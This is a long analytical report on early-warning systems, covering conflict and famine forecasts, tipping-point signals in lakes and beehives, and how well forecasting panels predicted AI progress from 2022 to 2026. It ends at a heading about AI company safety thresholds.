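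A cheap check before an expensive response can make a warning system worthwhile. Suppose each alarm sends engineers to inspect the river for $20,000, and they confirm 80% of the real floods and 10% of the false alarms. The towns then evacuate about 23 times instead of 114, spending $25 million on inspections and evacuations to avoid $64 million in losses. This works only if there is time to inspect and the engineers have evidence independent of the alarm. If they read the same faulty gauge that set off the alarm, they will confirm the false alarms too.

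### Forecasting civil wars and coups

US officials turned to statistical models of political crises after experts had repeatedly failed to predict major ones, according to USIP, a peace institute funded by Congress. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) describe it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. It forecasts civil wars, genocides, state collapses and the fall of democracies two years ahead. The researchers found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003, with new ones beginning in 1.9% of country-years.

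The researchers compared 117 countries on the way to a crisis with 351 stable ones from the same regions and years. They tried dozens of variables and kept four: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighboring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Type of government mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of a crisis were 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly polarized, winner-take-all politics as in full autocracies.

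In a tougher test, the researchers re-estimated the model for each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data, and ranked every eligible country by risk. The riskiest fifth included 18 of the 21 countries where a crisis began, a hit rate of 86%. It also included 233 country-years in which none began, a false alarm rate of 19%. Of all the alarms, 7% were right, about four times the share expected from picking countries at random.

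Goldstone and colleagues describe the model as more than 80% accurate, but in this test a forecaster who always predicted stability would have been right 98% of the time without ever giving a warning. Some of the false alarms were probably early rather than wrong. The researchers estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth have a crisis within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Infant mortality and political institutions change slowly, so they are much better for predicting where a crisis is likely than when it will happen.

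The test was also easier than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that included most of the test years. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked in the decade used for the test and was relatively poor afterward. The Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. If the causes of instability change over time, as Bowlsby and colleagues conclude, a warning model can become less accurate when they do.

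### First wars in peaceful countries

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) shows that much of the apparent success in forecasting conflict comes from countries that have just had one. The chance that fighting resumes in the next month is close to 40% just after it stops, but the monthly chance of an outbreak is only about 0.2% after ten years of peace. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of earlier violence, so a forecaster can look skilled by naming the same recently violent countries every month.

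Mueller and Rauh tried to predict the other outbreaks from more than four million newspaper articles. Software sorted the words into 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion, and a second program identified which mixtures of topics tended to come before violence. In countries with a long peace, articles about terrorism were almost twice as common before an outbreak as in quiet months. News about trade and the economy became scarcer.

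The forecasts were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen month before an outbreak gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen quiet month. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | AUC, all countries | AUC, at least ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

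Past violence is nearly useless for predicting first outbreaks, but news still helps. Even with an AUC of 0.79, the alarms are unreliable because the chance of a first outbreak in a given month is only 0.2%. As in the last row of the flood table, even with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, about 98 in 100 alarms would be wrong.

Mueller and Rauh argue that prevention can still pay. They assume that an outbreak does $100 billion of damage, and that an intervention costs $1 billion and prevents the outbreak one time in four. Acting on a correct alarm therefore avoids $25 billion of damage on average, so intervening pays when the risk of an outbreak exceeds about 4%. When they tested past forecasts, the best threshold was 4.7%. It would have led to about 25 interventions a month, of which 16% would have come before an outbreak. If interventions worked only one time in 20, the threshold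 would rise to about 20%.

The $100 billion damage figure is doubtful. Mueller and Rauh count a single death in armed conflict as an outbreak, but the World Bank estimate they cite for comparison, $226 billion in lost output, is for six years of the Syrian civil war. If the average outbreak did $10 billion of damage, alarms would have to be right 40% of the time to justify the same intervention.

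Two of their cases show that much also depends on how an outbreak is defined. The model raised its estimate for Lesotho in 2014, when soldiers fired shots in what looked like a coup attempt, but the conflict database recorded no deaths, so the alarm counts as false. The model missed the August 2020 violence in Belarus altogether.

### Slowing down before a tipping point

Both conflict models depend on patterns from past crises. A more ambitious idea from physics and ecology is that many different systems show the same signal before they tip. The signal, called critical slowing down, is that the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. If so, an observer could recognize an approaching collapse without having seen one of that kind before.

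A marble in a steep bowl quickly rolls back to the center after a nudge. If someone slowly flattens the bowl, the marble takes longer to return and wanders further, although the nudges are no stronger. In numbers, let *x* be a lake's distance from its normal state, and let a share *a* of any disturbance remain after a day:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* × *x*ₜ + new shock.

The correlation between one day's reading and the next, called autocorrelation, equals *a*. The variance of the readings is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². Both rise as *a* approaches 1, the value at which the lake no longer recovers.

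| Share of a disturbance left after a day | Time for half of it to fade | Autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 days | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 0.99 | 50 |

The theory applies when something pushes the system slowly toward a tipping point. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) explains that a system can also tip because of one large random shock or because conditions change too fast, and then there may be no slowing to detect. A government's secret decision to attack is closer to these cases than to a slow push.

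The best evidence comes from lakes. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) report adding 42 largemouth bass to a lake over two summers while leaving a neighboring lake alone. The bass bred and either ate the small fish or scared them off, which changed the numbers of tiny animals that graze on algae. Floating sensors measured the algae every five minutes. Variance and autocorrelation rose in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing, but the signals appeared during the change, not clearly before it began. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the experiment to give the best possible chance of detecting a warning, by changing the lake slowly, measuring constantly and using a second lake for comparison.

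A later experiment tested whether people could act on such a warning. The researchers added nutrients to a lake in Michigan until its indicators crossed preset limits, then stopped. *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) reports that the warning came more than two weeks before a bloom would have formed, and that the algae soon declined. A lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. The preset threshold clearly worked, but the warning was tested on only one lake, and the people watching the indicator also controlled the nutrients, which a water company downstream of 500 farms could not stop as quickly.

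Early warning signals have a poor record outside experiments. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of the field, describes shallow lakes as the ecosystems where the theory behind these signals should work best. But when O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined decades of plankton records from nine lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, they found that only four of the 18 plankton groups had gone through the kind of tipping point the theory describes. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a machine-learning model trained to spot tipping points also did badly.

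Beehives gave similar results. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten colonies, five of which collapsed after mites infested them. At the two temperature sampling rates tested, variance had AUCs of 0.32 and 0.53, and autocorrelation had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. But when the researchers set an alarm on it using the more frequent readings, the alarm eventually went off for all ten hives, including the five that survived. In simulations, variance and autocorrelation needed more than four years of data to give a statistically reliable signal, which is far too long because a colony can die within one or two years.

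### Choosing only the systems that collapsed

Much of the earlier evidence for critical slowing down came from records of past collapses, such as abrupt climate changes. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that selecting cases this way can create signals where there was nothing to detect. They compare this error to a 1968 California case in which a prosecutor argued that a couple must be guilty because hardly any innocent couple would match the witnesses' description. In a city of millions, several innocent couples might match. Similarly, stable systems very rarely collapse by chance, but anyone who searches the record for collapses will find the few that did.

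Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 animal populations in an environment that never deteriorated, and 266 died out by chance. Just before they collapsed, these populations were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation. This is because a population that dies out by chance must fall many times in a row, or it would recover. Successive readings during the fall resemble each other and end up far from the average, which looks just like slowing down.

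Although the populations did collapse, each was still more likely to recover than to die out when the alarm would have gone off. An official who acted on every such signal would mostly be responding to ordinary fluctuations. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can follow every copy of a system, including those that survive. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings add that collapses due purely to chance may never be detectable in advance.

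Others have found both false alarms and missed shifts. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but have no tipping point. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists shifts that came without detectable warning, and notes that random disturbances that persist and change over time can look like slowing down.

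### Famine warnings in Somalia

Famine forecasters have an advantage over ecologists because they know what causes famines and can measure those causes months ahead. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia, tracks rainfall, harvests, food prices and child malnutrition. In August 2010 it warned that a cooling of the Pacific Ocean would probably bring poor rains to East Africa. Those rains failed, and in March 2011 it warned that parts of Somalia could face famine if the next rains failed too, which they did.

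Most of the aid came only after the UN declared a famine on July 20, 2011. That was 11 months after the first warning and four months after the second. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, more than half children under five. Politics also delayed the response. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned the World Food Programme, and aid groups feared prosecution under US counterterrorism law if any of their supplies reached al-Shabaab.

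Donors had also been waiting for a famine declaration, which gives no lead time because it confirms a disaster that is already under way. Analysts declare a famine when at least 20% of households have almost no food, 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a region of a million people, that is 200 deaths a day.

In September 2022, after four failed rainy seasons, analysts projected famine in two districts by the end of the year. Aid agencies had already begun a large expansion, and by then the World Food Programme was reaching about four million people a month. The UN did not declare a famine. Researchers in London estimated that the drought still killed about 43,000 people that year, half of them young children.

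Aid probably prevented the famine forecast in 2022, with some help from rains that were slightly better than forecasters had feared. The warning would still count as a false alarm under a rule that requires a declared famine. The comparison with 2011 cannot show how many lives earlier action saved, because the two droughts differed in length, food prices and access for aid workers. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid, and resumed work later that year.

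### The designs side by side

The figures below are not strictly comparable because some designs have a record across hundreds of cases, while others became known because of one success. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Design | What it measures | Hits | False alarms | Lead time | Who must act | Action agreed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus growth forecasts, made in October | Economists' expectations | 14 of 153 recessions | 18 of 1,153 other years | 3 months before the recession year | Governments, central banks | No |
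| US yield curve | Interest rates | Every recession since 1969 | 2 of 10 inversions | Often about a year | Central bank, investors | No |
| Credit gap and debt service | Private debt | Threshold set to catch two thirds of past crises | 4 countries in 2017 | Up to 3 years | Bank regulators | Partly, through capital rules |
| Israel's devil's advocate unit, 2023 | Existing intelligence | 1 attack | – | 10 days | Army commanders | No |
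| US warnings about Ukraine | Troops, intercepts, human sources | 1 invasion | A wrong date in mid-February | Over 3 months | Ukraine and its allies | Mostly no |
| Metaculus on Ukraine | Volunteers' judgments | 1 invasion | The fall of Kyiv | 12 days to 5 weeks | Anyone at risk | No |
| Polymarket, all deadlines | Bets | 50% of events | 5.7% of quiet days | Up to 7 days | Anyone at risk | No |
| Disease alerts, 2019 | Reports from doctors and news | 1 pandemic | – | 3 weeks before Taiwan's first case | Health officials | In Taiwan, largely |
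| Political Instability Task Force | Institutions, infant mortality, conflict nearby | 18 of 21 crises | 19% of quiet country-years | 2 years | Foreign ministries, aid agencies | No |
| News-based conflict model | Newspaper topics, past violence | – | 84% of alarms | 1 month | Foreign ministries, aid agencies | No |
| Lake experiments | Algae and related readings | 2 of 2 shifts | – | 2 weeks to over a year | The researchers | In one of the two |
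| Beehive temperature | Average temperature | 5 of 5 collapses | 5 of 5 surviving hives | Perhaps weeks | Beekeepers | No |
| Famine warnings, Somalia | Rain, prices, malnutrition | 1 famine, in 2011 | 2022, unless aid prevented the famine | 4 to 11 months in 2011 | Donors, aid agencies | Mostly no |

Many of these designs detected something, but far fewer led anyone to act in time. The clearest cases of timely action are Taiwan in 2020, the lake where researchers stopped adding nutrients and, probably, Somalia in 2022.

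### Four possible reasons for success

Direct physical measurement seems to help. Rainfall and malnutrition surveys supported the famine warnings, and satellite pictures of troops made the American warning about Ukraine harder to dismiss. Neither kind of evidence depended on what forecasters believed. But Israel could also see the armies massing in 1973 and was still surprised by the attack. The choice of measurement matters too, since in some of the beehives the temperature stayed steady while the colony shrank. These cases suggest that physical measurements can show that a disaster has become possible, but are weaker evidence of whether a person will choose to cause it.

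Sources independent of the consensus have a mixed record. The yield curve and the American warning about Ukraine both did better than the prevailing view, but the curve also gave the same false alarm as economists about a recession in 2022. A source can also be independent but useless, like the variance of a beehive's temperature. Slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics describe superforecasters as about as accurate as the Task Force's model. Combining the two would help most if they missed different crises, but their similar overall accuracy doesn't show whether they did.

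The case for first responses that require few resources rests more on arithmetic than on history. Taiwan's inspections of flights from Wuhan are the one clear success, and Taiwan had other advantages. Commanders at the Gaza border in 2023 could have taken similarly modest steps but did not. Even modest steps have a drawback if a false alarm makes the next response harder to justify, as Israel's alert of spring 1973 did.

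The clearest evidence for agreeing on a response in advance comes from the Michigan lake. Taiwan, where officials already had plans and legal powers, provides some further support. Aid agencies have begun to adopt the idea. In July 2020 a UN emergency fund released about $5 million for Bangladesh as soon as flood forecasts passed preset levels, and many families received cash before the water peaked. The best argument for such rules is Somalia in 2011, where donors spent months deciding despite good forecasts. However, Bangladesh floods often enough for officials to test a trigger against past years. Without that history, nobody can say how often a rule will produce false alarms, and a rule fitted to old crises may miss a new kind, as the Task Force's model increasingly did after 2004.

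## AI progress from 2022 to 2026 against what forecasting panels expected

Unlike floods in Bangladesh, AI has no history of crises against which to test a trigger, but many forecasts of its progress from past years can now be checked. Between 2022 and 2026, most panels expected AI systems to improve more slowly than they did. The panels did better on the wider economy, where most forecasters expected AI to have small effects and have so far been right.

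### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores a few years ahead to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

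By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four were about how well AI would do on difficult tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
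| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If you multiply each group's four probabilities together, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. Advances in the same kind of language model produced all four results, so they amount to little more than one surprise. The ratio would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results had been independent. Similarly, when 15 disease modelers missed the same number in March 2020, their errors were not 15 independent misses.

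Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The participants' pooled forecast, the median, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the first rule, and none that it beat the second. The comparison covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI, so it doesn't prove that extending a trend would have predicted the AI scores. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

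Forecasters overestimated progress in some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. One possible reason forecasters underestimated AI but not these technologies is that an AI company can offer a better model to all its users at once, while carbon capture requires building more plants.

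The tournament also tested whether argument could settle disagreements about long-term danger. The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. The short-term results haven't settled the disagreement either, because people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100.

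A clearer test will come in 2030, the deadline for a forecast on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%, though only five specialists answered.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median answer was 2060 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 2047 a year later.

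The answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view for either question to measure.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2024. OpenAI published an AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the researchers' median estimate.

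*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes this comparison and scores several groups of forecasters, including Todd. The 2054 estimate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, because machines that can do every task better than people by 2047 should be able to prove theorems by then, although the two surveys did not have identical respondents.

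### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. Its 339 experts include prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey.

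Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The expert figures below come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A dash means the report's summary gives no figure.

| Deadline | Lowest quarter of experts | Median | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | 10% | – |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
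| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

Much of the dispute was about which evidence to use. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within about 18 months. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. That base rate came from a period when only people were working on the problems. It was a sound starting point unless AI had changed the process, and the experts disagreed about whether it had.

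Panel averages hide this kind of split. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Profession explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, so adding another profession would probably not have moved the median much.

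### Questions that did not measure what they seemed to

The panel's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", even though AI solved a Millennium problem within about a year of the survey. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that Clay first requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution from September 2026 therefore cannot qualify before September 2028. If the question resolves "no", the panel's 10% forecast will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

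Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% mostly reflected a judgment about the Clay Institute's rules, and the 40% was twice the panel's median. Todd's own forecast for 2027 was 7%, which Todd calls "woefully off". It was far off as an estimate of what AI could do, but it should score well under the panel's rules.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, which partly reflects how long journals take to publish.

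Another LEAP result needed correcting. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, one of three the panel considered for AI in 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

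According to a note on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording after the blogger titotal explained the error. The correct reading is that experts expected, on average, 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. The institute's researchers replied that people who expected slower progress could still choose that scenario as the "best match". That is a fair reading of the question, but calling such a capable system "slow" may still have influenced how people answered.

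A later survey wave shows how a forecasting question can exclude the event that officials care about. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed on June 10, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the order did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

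### Forecasts that events overtook within months

Question wording cannot explain most of the panel's errors on test scores. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model can complete at a set success rate. LEAP used a rate of 80%.

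The table draws on Murphy and colleagues, Todd, and two later reports from the Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Measure | When experts answered | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
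| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commenting on the institute's report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

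The time horizon forecast is harder to excuse, because the panel had already seen its earlier estimates fail. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the experts did. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of an Anthropic model 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed.

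Panelists have revised their broader views only slightly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. These small changes resemble the slow revision of economic forecasts, but they could also come from panelists who accept that models were improving faster than expected and still think companies will be slow to use them.

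By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. The panel defined AGI as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation. Both groups thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Errors about the pace of AI progress also distort estimates of its danger. In the wave that closed in June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. An official who accepted the panel's forecast of the pace would therefore also have accepted a lower estimate of the risk.

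### A crowd that came close

A group of 421 people forecast AI test scores for 2025 fairly well. The website AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
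| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The crowd's forecast benefited from news that came out while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before the announcement had a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 exceeded their forecast a year early. Those who answered afterward gave much higher forecasts.

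These forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Members who expected such machines later than 2030 forecast the 2025 results at least as well as the others, so accuracy on those results doesn't show which side is right about 2030.

The crowd's record outside the tests was mixed. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and they reached $30.4 billion. Even people who expected an AI revolution forecast too little revenue. The crowd gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which happened. It expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

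### Bold forecasts that missed

The best-known bold forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI automates its own development during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75% after getting more data.

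The scenario overestimated progress on software repairs, predicting a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025 when the actual score was 74.5%. It expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion in June, four months early, but slightly underestimated the company's revenue. Its accuracy on METR's time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress matched the scenario's intended trajectory but was only two thirds as fast as its published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

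After 2025 the group's expectations were fairly cautious by its own standards. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Nine months later the group found that it had underestimated the pace of progress. METR had estimated that AI was substantially speeding up progress at Anthropic, and the group calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, in a forecast they had published less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

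The update's forecasters all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecasts of progress were too fast in 2025 and too slow in 2026, which is evidence against a simple bias toward alarm.

The 4% is a less clear miss than the Olympiad forecast. Everyone could see that AI had reached gold-medal standard, whereas the 1.7 is an estimate derived from another estimate with a wide range. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the model was much less wrong. The group also warned that it had written the update quickly and might have made modeling errors.

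Some company leaders made bolder forecasts. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary mistakes models still made in 2025. Todd still judges that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd chose the questions and also scored a personal forecasting record, so this test is less systematic than the tournament.

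### The economy changed less

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that they were right. AI revenue did grow much faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure in July. But even $100 billion is small compared with an economy of roughly $30 trillion.

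There was a similar split in an older tournament on Metaculus. An analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters are therefore not always too cautious about AI, although the test scores alone might suggest that they are.

But forecasters deserve limited credit for being right about growth and jobs. Large economies seldom change much in a year or two, so it was easy to predict no visible effect from AI, just as it was easy for Anna to forecast a 2% chance of war. The result is good evidence that companies have taken time to reorganize work around AI, but weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

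### A steady trend or a regime change?

If AI progress followed a steady trend, the panels failed because they would not extrapolate it. But if the trend became steeper, even careful forecasters who extrapolated it could have guessed too low. FrontierMath shows how hard it was to tell the two cases apart.

A score cannot pass 100%, so one way to extend a trend is to use the odds, the number of problems solved divided by the number missed. The odds roughly doubled in 2025 if measured from the 24% score at the end of 2024, and grew 34-fold if measured from 2%, the record just before o3. The table extends each rate for another nine months.

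| Starting score, late 2024 | Growth in the odds to the end of 2025 | Extrapolated score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, with o3 | 2.2-fold | 55% |
| 2%, before o3 | 34-fold | 91% |
| Actual score | | 94% |

The two starting points are only a few weeks apart. A forecaster who treated o3 as a one-time jump would have expected 55%, while one who treated it as part of the trend would have come close to the actual score. These figures are rough because scores from different testing methods are not exactly comparable, but no plausible correction would close the gap between them.

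Todd describes having to decide in early 2025 whether AI progress, which had recently sped up, would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. Splitting the difference was sensible at the time, because even a perfect reasoner would not accept a regime change after one signal, but it became less sensible as evidence for the faster trend accumulated during 2025.

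The time horizon forecasts contain both kinds of error. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, that rate gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly the experts' median forecast. But the doubling time had already fallen to closer to four months after 2024. That rate gives about 6.4 hours, near Todd's forecast of six.

In the longer forecast, the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2028, but even the older, slower trend would reach it in September 2027. Panelists may have had good reasons to predict a slowdown, such as limits on computing power, but it would have had to begin almost at once for their forecasts to be right.

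On this evidence, forecasting panels underestimated progress from 2022 to early 2026 in large part because they gave too little weight to measured trends, and a faster pace after 2024 made the error larger. A speedup from AI doing AI research, by contrast, would be a regime change, because people did nearly all the research behind past rates of progress. The November 2026 estimate is a reason to think that such a speedup may have begun.

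Forecasters who correctly predicted AI test results may have no special advantage in judging how AI will develop. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that they succeeded by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their record on politics, geopolitics and culture is weaker, and Nardo expects those subjects to matter more to how AI develops.

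## AI company thresholds and the dispute over automated research in 2026

Even if forecasting panels underestimate AI progress, developers could act in time by deciding beforehand what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks of this kind. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met one of its thresholds for AI speeding up AI research. Days earlier, outside evaluators had concluded that the company might already have crossed it in July.

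### How a threshold works

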